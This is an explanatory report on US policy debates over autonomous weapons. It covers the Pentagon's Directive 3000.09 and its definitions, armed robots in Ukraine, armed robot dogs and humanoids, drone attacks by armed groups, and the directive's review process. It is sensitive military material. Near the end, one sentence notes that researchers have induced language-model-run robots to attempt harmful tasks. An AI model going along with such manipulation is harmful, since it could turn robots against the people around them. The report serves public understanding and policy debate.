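# Armed robots and autonomous weapons: the arguments in US policy debates, 2023 and since

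## What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the US defence department's wording and is broader than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. Guns that have defended American warships since 1980 meet it. A remotely piloted drone does not if a person picks each target, however advanced the drone is.

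Armed robots and autonomous weapons, once debated mainly by specialists, have become a subject of general politics for two reasons. First, software that recognises objects in images now fits on small drones and robots, so these machines can find, follow and attack things with less and less human involvement. Second, companies sell capable mobile robots for civilian work, and armies, police forces or individuals can arm them. Americans disagree about whether the military should field such weapons quickly, whether a treaty or an act of Congress should limit them, and whether police should have them at all. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different machines.

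### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. A simple version has six steps. Search means pointing sensors at a place, such as a radar at the sky or a camera at a road. Detection means noticing that something is there. Identification means labeling it, for example as a missile, tank or bus. Decision means choosing to attack it. Firing covers the launch and any steering on the way, and assessment means checking whether the attack worked.

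Machines can do all six, at least in some settings. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. The U.S. Navy says the Phalanx performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment".

Recent AI has made the most difference to how weapons identify targets. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the department's policy on these weapons, described the newer method in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Engineers train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures, on one narrow kind of object, such as Russian tanks. The weapon flies to an area, switches on its sensor and checks images until the classifier detects a tank, which the weapon then attacks. A weapon can identify its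 target correctly without taking account of what is around it. Horowitz gives the example of an older missile that homes in on radar signals and, once launched, will go for the radar even if the radar is on top of a school or a hospital.

The official definitions depend on the fourth step, the decision. If a person chose the target, the weapon does not count as autonomous, even if software handles the other five steps.

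### The Pentagon's three terms

The definitions come from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a policy the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the final approach. An autonomous weapon system can engage targets that no operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes supervised systems as autonomous because they select targets themselves.

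Under the directive, an operator can "select" a particular group of targets, such as a specific flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. The directive also treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, even though they may lock on to something only after launch, as long as the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen target.

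Under the Pentagon's definitions, whether a radar-homing weapon counts as autonomous can depend on whether somebody had a particular radar in mind beforehand. A pilot who knows of an enemy radar and launches a radar-homing missile at it has used a semi-autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radars since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the same definitions, as Tan wrote in July 2026 in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Both weapons home on radar signals, and nobody steers either of them at the end.

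The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It counts laser-guided munitions as hand-guided.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses looser terms. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself but they can veto the attack, and "out of the loop" if they can neither approve nor veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for members of Congress, matches these labels to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* attributes the labels to the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

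The labels are convenient, but they have misled even people who work in the field. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then working on defences against drones at the Pentagon, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "simply wrong". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, confirmed that the drafters deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the directive.

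Horowitz would rather drop the loop labels, because there is more than one loop. A promise to keep a human in the loop could refer to a commander who authorises a mission or a gunner who approves each shot. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without saying what level is appropriate. The Red Cross, campaigners and many states prefer a stricter phrase, "meaningful human control", which also lacks an agreed definition.

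### One robot under three arrangements

Take a tracked robot with cameras, a gun and a radio link, and give it the job of stopping enemy vehicles on a road.

Under the semi-autonomous arrangement, the robot monitors the road, detects a vehicle and labels it. The operator looks at the picture and either selects or rejects that vehicle. The robot aims and fires only after the operator selects it. If jamming cuts the radio link before the operator has selected a target, the robot cannot attack.

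If the robot is an operator-supervised weapon, it picks the vehicle and begins the engagement while the operator watches on a screen and can stop it. How effective that veto is depends on how many seconds pass between the robot labeling the vehicle and firing, how many robots the operator is watching, and whether the link holds.

When the robot operates without supervision, the operator sets a stretch of road, a period of time and a class of target, switches the robot on and has no further part in the attack. The operator has decided, possibly hours earlier, to attack a kind of vehicle on that road, but nobody has decided to attack the particular vehicle that the robot selects.

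| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Detect | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Identify | Robot suggests, operator checks | Robot | Robot |
| Decide | Operator | Robot, subject to veto | Robot, within preset limits |
| Fire | Robot | Robot, subject to veto | Robot |
| Assess | Robot and operator | Robot, operator watching | Robot |

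The hardware is the same in every column, and a software setting or a change of orders can move the robot from one to another. The Lieber Institute gives a real example, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells and could fall under any of the Pentagon's three terms depending on how a unit uses it. Just Security gives a more recent example, Anduril's Altius drones. An Altius can run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

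The official definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons seem to overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can attack on its own, but whose users intend that it never will, seems to fit both. Outsiders have even less information to judge by. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating forces in Libya, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its maker disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to perform its strikes.

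A ground robot is also close to the hardest case for autonomy. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission, because it could meet such varied circumstances and targets on land. As a rule of thumb, autonomous weapons are more plausible on "cleaner" battlefields, such as open sky or open sea, than on a road that farmers and buses use.

### Autonomy before modern AI

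Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University, trace the idea back more than a century in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised the same device would guide torpedoes. In the Vietnam War the United States dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges people had identified as targets. The Patriot, an Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, followed in the 1980s, when ship-defence guns like the Phalanx also came into wider use.

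These defences exist because they can react faster than people. A sailor normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, but switches it to an automatic mode if more missiles are coming in than a person can track and engage. Navy ships in the Red Sea have used the gun against missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, mostly with simple rule-following software.

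This history shows that autonomy in weapons already exists, but it is weaker evidence that the next weapons will be safe. The Phalanx and the Patriot shoot at objects in the air that approach fast, and few harmless objects in a combat zone look like them. Horowitz concedes that it is easier to imagine proving that an autonomous weapon works against ships or planes than against individual people, where software would have to judge who is a combatant. The directive similarly treats weapons differently depending on their targets. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment can skip the extra review by senior officials that most other autonomous weapons need.

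### AI that advises, AI that aims, and language models

A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for instance, gathers intelligence into a dashboard for commanders and may produce recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, place such software at an earlier stage of war than any weapon. Leaders first decide to start an operation. Staff then work out what to strike, perhaps with such software. After that, operators use particular weapons, which may be autonomous to varying degrees. A force could use AI to draw up its target list and then attack with unguided shells, or use an autonomous weapon against targets that people chose without AI.

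That makes decision support different from a weapon, though not obviously safer. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries much more about "automation bias", people's tendency to trust software more than its reliability deserves, than about a rogue swarm of drones. He said it worries him most among senior leaders looking at dashboards.

The AI inside a weapon is usually small and narrow, because it has to run on the weapon's own computer, often with no outside connection, and do one job, such as recognising a type of vehicle. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots like Claude, are poorly suited to this. Horowitz and Kahn write that it is not yet clear what such a model would add to an autonomous weapon, and that it would greatly increase the testing needed to show that the weapon works. Horowitz also argues that a model running only in a distant data centre cannot power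 an autonomous weapon, because such a weapon generally operates without a data link. That is true of unsupervised weapons, but the Pentagon also classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, and those have a link while someone is watching them.

Confusion between these technologies contributed to the public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in early 2026. The break was partly about what Anthropic meant by "fully autonomous weapons".

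### Arguments over the definition

Definitions vary widely. In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard that Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* treats as bordering on general artificial intelligence. According to DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, the Red Cross looks at whether a weapon has autonomy in its "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Campaigners sometimes use a much narrower definition. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* defines a "lethal" autonomous weapon as one whose target is a human being, which excludes missile defences.

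Two expert statements from March 2026 can both be right only if they refer to different weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", while Horowitz said that some 40 militaries had fielded autonomous weapons for decades.

In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn propose asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They treat autonomy as the amount of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and they say it depends on the technology and on the choices of the people who use it. This description seems correct, and the example of the robot on the road supports it. But a law or a review process has to apply to some weapons and not to others, so somebody must still decide how much discretion is enough to trigger it.

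Tan accepts the spectrum and wants to improve the existing distinctions, in response to a presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. One proposed change concerns the term "specific target group". If a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The question is whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one. If they do, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets in any real sense, and it would be unclear how to hold the commander responsible for an unlawful strike, according to Just Security. Tan also wants terms that cover AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. The company Scale AI promotes their use as "agentic warfare". With these agents,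 the autonomy might lie in a network of software and machines rather than in any single weapon.

Diplomats have faced the same two problems. On 4 September 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, adopted a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair explains that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone like the Altius could therefore fall within the Geneva description even if its users always approve each target. The chair's reading of target groups is close to the Pentagon's. People must have determined the group themselves,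 and giving the machine a class of targets to choose from does not count as doing so.

It remains unsettled which parts of a network count as part of the weapon. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), points out that wording that covers "a combination" of components "operating together" might include a distant sensor merely because its data could feed an attack. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as part of a weapon.

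### The law that applies to every weapon

Commanders and operators have to comply with the law of war (also called international humanitarian law) when they use a weapon, however it is classified. Three of the law's rules come up constantly in arguments about autonomy.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
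- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

### Washington in 2023

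The Pentagon reissued its directive on 25 January 2023. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, read the new version as intended to ease the way for new autonomous weapons. In February the State Department issued a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI and invited other countries to join. In August the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. In November Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme could force the United States to decide which autonomous weapons it was ready to use.

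## How AI-enabled robots become weapons

The Pentagon's directive and Replicator concern machines that the military buys as weapons, but robots can become weapons in other ways. An army or its supplier can fit a weapon to a robot sold for civilian work, and a private person or an armed group can do the same with a robot or drone bought online. Someone can also take over or misdirect a robot that carries no weapon.

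AI can help in each case by steering without a pilot, recognising targets or coordinating many machines. So far it has helped less than the videos suggest. In the cases below where the shooter is known, a person fired the weapon by remote control.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Armed ground robots predate the electronic computer. The French army deployed a remote-controlled one, the Schneider Crocodile, in the First World War (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*). Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States fielded crude prototypes nearly a century ago (Washington Monthly, 2026).

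Ground robots became common in Ukraine, at first for carrying loads. Most look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks, and both armies use them to supply isolated positions and bring out the wounded. Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 7,000 missions in a single month, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 for August 2026. These totals combine deliveries and evacuations with attacks, so nobody can tell from them how often the robots shoot.

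Individual attacks are better documented. In the summer of 2025, Ukrainian soldiers sent several small remote-controlled vehicles loaded with explosives towards a Russian position in the Kharkiv region. One blew up while the others waited nearby. Two Russian soldiers then held up a cardboard sign and surrendered, according to the Deccan Herald's description of a video. The soldiers' brigade said no infantry took part, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*.

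Claims about what happened first in this war deserve some caution. The Lowy Institute describes a surrender near Lyman in January 2026 as probably the first to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, UNITED24 Media reported. The Kharkiv assault seems to fit both descriptions, and Zelenskyy may have been referring to it.

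Other Ukrainian robots carry machine guns. One of them, the Droid TW 12.7, held a position for about 45 days under remote control, according to *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026). Noone describes a fight north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, where five Russian soldiers were hiding in buildings behind Ukrainian lines. Human operators killed them using three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns. In July 2026 Ukraine put a machine-gun robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-occupied coast, but the outcome of that raid is unclear.

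Axe (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, that Russian drones had defeated the attack. "Zero soldiers" means that nobody went forward with the robots. They very probably had operators elsewhere, since Noone had reported five weeks earlier that Ukraine's progress with ground robots depended on a reliable link between the robots and their operators.

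AI plays a supporting role. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added software that detects and identifies targets from several cameras, including thermal ones, so that operators notice people and movement from further away. People still seem to do most of the coordination, as they did at Dobropillya, where they controlled all five machines.

In June 2026 the US Army tested "weapon autonomy" fire-control software on a remotely operated weapon station, according to *Tech Test*, a captioned Army photograph (Kowal, 2026). If software like this works, an existing remote-controlled weapon could become more autonomous without much new hardware.

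For now, the biggest problem for ground robots is reaching the fight. One Ukrainian officer described conditions in which Russian drones and rough ground stop them from reaching their destination four times out of five. A corps commander has argued that ground robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026. The Lowy Institute is more doubtful that robots can replace soldiers, who still have to clear trenches and buildings.

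Communications are the other weak point. Russian forces can jam ordinary radio, so Ukrainian crews rely on the satellite internet service Starlink, with radio and airborne relays as backups. Starlink blocked Russia's military use of its terminals in February 2026, and Russia is now working with China on cheaper ways to block the service.

A fully autonomous robot would not need the link, and both armies already use increasingly autonomous drones in the air. Autonomy is harder on the ground. Noone writes that even the latest machine vision struggles to find a way across the churned-up land between the armies. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the London think tank RUSI, expects the Ukrainians to solve this eventually.

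Under the Pentagon's definitions, whether an armed robot counts as autonomous depends on which tasks it automates. A robot that drove itself through a jammed area, then waited for an operator to select a target, would still be semi-autonomous.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have attracted a lot of attention despite having little record of fighting. The most publicised American example is Phantom, made by Foundation, a San Francisco start-up. In November 2025 the company said that humans would operate its robots and decide whether to fire, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025).

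By June 2026 that position had loosened. Foundation's co-founder Sankaet Pathak still wanted humans to approve lethal force, but with exceptions, such as when a robot might have to fire by itself to avoid a catastrophe. Pathak's comments appear in a BBC article by Corbyn, in *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?*

Corbyn also reported that Ukraine's military was testing two Phantoms, including with weapons, and that Foundation had $24 million in research contracts to pilot its technology with the US military. Pathak said the US pilot program covered handling weapons but not firing them.

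Later reporting casts doubt on much of this. *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, published by Focal News in November 2026, examined Foundation's claim that it had sent two robots to Ukraine in February. A journalist who travelled with the team said the robots never crossed the border, and the Ukrainian defence technology organisation Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations took place. Federal spending records show no $24 million Pentagon contract with Foundation, though a subsidiary holds four contracts worth $3.22 million in total.

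Pathak's own timetable also seems inconsistent with weapon tests in Ukraine by June. In July Pathak told Euronews that testing of weapons on the robots could begin "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

The robot that Corbyn saw was far from able to do a soldier's job. It had no battery, could not get up after a fall, and had weak hands without proper wrists. Pathak says the next model will run for about six hours. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at a Florida research institute, told Corbyn that would be "very impressive". During a visit in July, a Phantom failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes.

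Even with better hardware, robots would have trouble recognizing people. Griffin said that human soldiers have easily fooled AI systems with tricks such as somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. Soldiers would presumably find more ways to fool these systems if their lives depended on it.

Armies are still interested in humanoid robots. The US Army has run a competition to explore military uses for them, although Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, judges that mass production of armed humanoids is a long way off. The official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army has called on researchers to move robotics from the laboratory into military training faster, according to *China prepares humanoid robots for war* (Williams, 2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation.

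CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away* cites a Chinese developer's estimate of five to ten years. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is a decade or more behind the market's expectations. The Ukrainian army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

None of these reports documents a humanoid robot firing at a person.

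### Commercial robots that armies arm

When armies and their suppliers arm a general-purpose robot, they often choose one with four legs. These "robot dogs" can climb stairs and cross ground that stops wheeled vehicles, and companies sell them for work such as inspection and patrols.

On 11 October 2021, a robot dog with a rifle on its back went on display at an Army trade show in Washington. Ghost Robotics made the robot, and SWORD Defense made the weapon. The robot appeared to be Ghost's first to carry a real weapon, according to The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*.

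Ghost Robotics said that an operator fully controlled the weapon and that it had no autonomous capabilities "in its present form". SWORD Defense (2021) likewise described it as remotely operated, and said it was intended for the military.

The robot's advanced software controlled how it walked. Ghost's chief executive said that the robot computed the forces on each leg 2,000 times a second and could climb stairs with its sensors switched off. The War Zone suggested that a later version might use AI to lock on to possible threats and leave the decision to fire to an operator. Small-arms sights with similar abilities were already on sale.

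Ten months later, in August 2022, a little-known Russian company showed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. Reporters soon noticed that it looked like the Go1, a $2,700 companion robot from the Chinese company Unitree (The Moscow Times, *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot*, 2022).

The Russian developers said that their robot could shoot. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* disputed this and added that the robot's battery lasted no more than a couple of hours. Fudzilla reported that Unitree, the robot's manufacturer, had said a few weeks earlier that it made only civilian products and opposed harmful modifications. Someone was evidently still able to buy one of its robots and put a weapon on it.

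US Marines did so next. On 9 September 2023, at their base at Twentynine Palms in California, Marines and Navy scientists fired a rocket launcher from a four-legged robot they called a "robotic goat". In the official account, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (Bray, 2023), an officer said the aim was to let a Marine work the safety catches and trigger remotely from behind cover.

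The robot was another Unitree Go1, according to The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher*. The Marines described the exercise as a test of the robot's ability to acquire and attack targets. In the video, though, it stands still between sandbags and fires what appears to be a small training rocket. The video is decent evidence that a cheap commercial robot can hold a launcher while somebody fires it remotely, but it does little to show that such a robot could find a tank or survive approaching one.

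In July 2023 the Army was exploring how to add its new infantry rifle to a more capable robot, Ghost's Vision 60, and had already experimented with a carbine on it, according to Roaten's *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry*. The Army hoped to make the robots cheap enough to lose in battle, so that they could take risks in place of soldiers. An Army spokesperson described the rifle project as exploring the "realm of the possible", according to The Defense Post's *US Army Mulls Outfitting Robot Dogs With Next-Gen Squad Weapon*.

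The Army later found a more specific job for the armed Vision 60, shooting at drones. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* describes one shown at Fort Drum in New York alongside other defences against drones. By October 2024 the Army was testing robot dogs with AI-enabled rifles in the Middle East, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). Shooting at drones is probably a better task for AI than shooting at people, for the same reasons that navies and armies automated missile defences early.

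Dean Fankhauser, who runs an advisory firm on humanoid robots, told Corbyn in 2026 that armed robot dogs had not featured much in active warfare. Tollast still thinks they are much more likely than humanoids to be seen at the front in Ukraine.

### Robots and drones in private hands

In March 2022 Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born technology entrepreneur, posted a video of a robot dog firing a submachine gun at a row of targets in the snow. The video spread widely that July. The robot looked like a model anyone could buy online for about $3,000. An individual could arm one for less than the price of a new Vespa scooter, according to The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range*.

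The robot dog in the video shot poorly. VICE's *Robot Dog Not So Cute With Submachine Gun Strapped to Its Back* pointed out that the barrel climbed as the gun fired and that the robot then needed a moment to regain its balance. VICE thought someone off camera was probably pulling the trigger.

The software here mostly made the robot walk. Few people could build a legged robot, but anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy one that keeps its own balance. Aiming, recoil and battery life remain problems, and the buyer would have to add any ability to choose targets.

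Drones are the more serious case, because armed groups have already used them in attacks. Islamic State fighters dropped small explosives from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. Hamas used drones in its attack on southern Israel in October 2023. The War Zone's article on the Marines' test cited this use as further evidence that cheap drones with improvised weapons threaten even national armies.

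As far as is publicly known, people piloted the drones in these attacks, and the onboard electronics mainly kept the aircraft stable. Small drones carry little and fly for a short time, and defenders can jam their radio links. Target recognition would make jamming less effective, because a drone could finish an attack without a radio link. Software that coordinated several drones would also let a small group attack with more drones than it has pilots. The drones would still misidentify some targets, but that matters less to a group that intends to kill civilians.

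An unarmed robot can also do harm if an outsider takes it over or misdirects it. Researchers have induced robots run by language models to attempt harmful tasks, and The Insider said the consumer robot at the Russian arms fair was easy to hack.

### Weaponisation without autonomy

Most of the armed robots in these cases were remote-controlled, though we have this largely on the word of armies and manufacturers, and videos rarely show who pressed the trigger. The effort Ukrainian crews put into their satellite links is better evidence, because they would have much less reason to fear jamming if their robots could already fight alone.

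The worry about weaponisation is separate from the worry about autonomy. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the rifle that companies put on a robot dog in 2021 or the remote-controlled robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016, because human operators controlled both. Several robot makers have pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, but that pledge does not cover purpose-built autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx.

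The two worries could still converge. An army with thousands of remote-controlled robots has a strong incentive to let them keep operating without the link if it loses many of them whenever the enemy jams it.

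## The Pentagon's position: permit autonomous weapons subject to review

Pentagon policy allows the US military to develop autonomous weapons, so it could turn to autonomous robots if it keeps losing remote-controlled ones to jamming. The policy, set out in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, bans no category of autonomous weapon. It requires developers to leave room for human judgment and to test the weapon thoroughly, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it.

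### The official case

The Pentagon bases its argument on the law of war, which already binds the people who use weapons. The Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), which announced the new directive, stressed that commanders and operators must still act with appropriate care and within that law. A commander who sends a weapon where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians is probably already breaking the law, so on this view no new treaty is needed to ban this.

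In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government also argued that weapons with automated target identification and tracking can hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. The evidence is disputed, but if the claim is right, a ban meant to save lives would lead to some deaths that these weapons could have prevented.

The third argument is that the risk depends on the weapon and where it is used. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea poses different risks from a drone that hunts people in a town. The drafters of a ban have to decide in advance which weapons to prohibit, whereas a reviewer can consider one weapon, its targets and its surroundings. The United States therefore opposed a treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.

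The legal argument is strong but limited. The law of war mostly concerns what attackers must do, and it sets no numerical standard for how reliable a machine must be before they may rely on it. The Pentagon addresses this gap through testing and review, so its case against a ban depends on their quality.

### What the directive covers

The directive covers the U.S. Department of Defense's design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not their force is lethal. It binds only the department, including the armed services. It does not cover police forces, border agencies or the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones.

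The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or unexploded ordnance. A mine comes close to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon because it attacks whatever sets it off, but mines have their own body of law and policy.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as software that proposes targets. This exclusion is less noticed but may matter more now. The Pentagon does not have to put a program like Maven through the directive's review, even if officers approve hundreds of its suggestions. The directive does not cover a robot dog either until the military mounts a gun on it.

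### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Developers must design weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that the Pentagon deliberately left vague. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment, according to Just Security. A 2018 US paper added that it can also differ between functions of the same weapon.

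The Congressional Research Service describes judgment here as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not mean manual control. For example, a commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that the only ships in it are enemy warships, and launch a weapon that will choose among them for an hour. That could count as appropriate judgment, although nobody approved the attack on any particular ship.

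US policy does not generally require a human in the loop, although people often claim it does. The mistake is understandable, because the directive encourages keeping one. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected skip the senior review, which gives program managers in a hurry a good reason to build them. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does commit the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

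Tan, writing in Just Security, interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Tan knows of no report that the military has deployed one, but the Pentagon has never explicitly denied doing so. The directive's text doesn't settle this, since it allows such a weapon once the right officials have approved it.

### Testing

Directive 3000.09 requires testing for every weapon it covers, including those that need no senior review. The testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.

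Some of the duties suit software that keeps changing. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior, check that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data, and confirm that the safety features still work after an update. Operators need controls they can understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets no numerical threshold itself. Under its definition of failure, developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking anything. This is reasonable for a weapon, but it means the level of protection depends on what testers and officials are willing to accept.

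Much of the work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans of the largest programs. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A cut of that size could weaken the directive in practice, even if its text stayed the same.

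### Who has to approve a weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before it is put into operational use. Two of them are the same each time: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before operational use.

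Testing, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but using a prototype in real operations does. Such a prototype therefore needs the second approval, however the Pentagon bought it.

Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons intended for four kinds of use:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only equipment as targets, such as missiles or drones.
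- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again with only equipment as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming its electronics.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, but none that target people. It permits those only after the review or with a waiver. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to ensure that someone documents why the exemption applies.

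### An invented weapon goes through the process

Suppose a company offers the Navy the Sandpiper, an imaginary drone that attacks small boats. In one version, an operator watches the drone's camera feed and selects a boat, and the drone follows and hits it. This makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon, so the program office records why it is exempt and no under secretary has to review it.

Then jamming ruins an exercise, and the company proposes a software update. With the update, if the radio link drops, the Sandpiper will search a preset area of sea for up to 40 minutes and attack any boat that its image classifier labels as an enemy attack craft. The drone looks the same, but it can now select its own targets. It isn't defending anything and it carries explosives, so none of the exemptions applies and the Navy has to send it for senior review.

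Before formal development, the three officials have to verify seven things about the design and the plans for testing it. For the Sandpiper, the difficult ones would probably be whether the commander who draws the box of sea will know enough about the fishing boats and other traffic there to exercise real judgment, and what the drone does after the fortieth minute. It has to break off then, because it has no link through which to ask for instructions. The officials must also check that the design accounts for risks to boats that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete.

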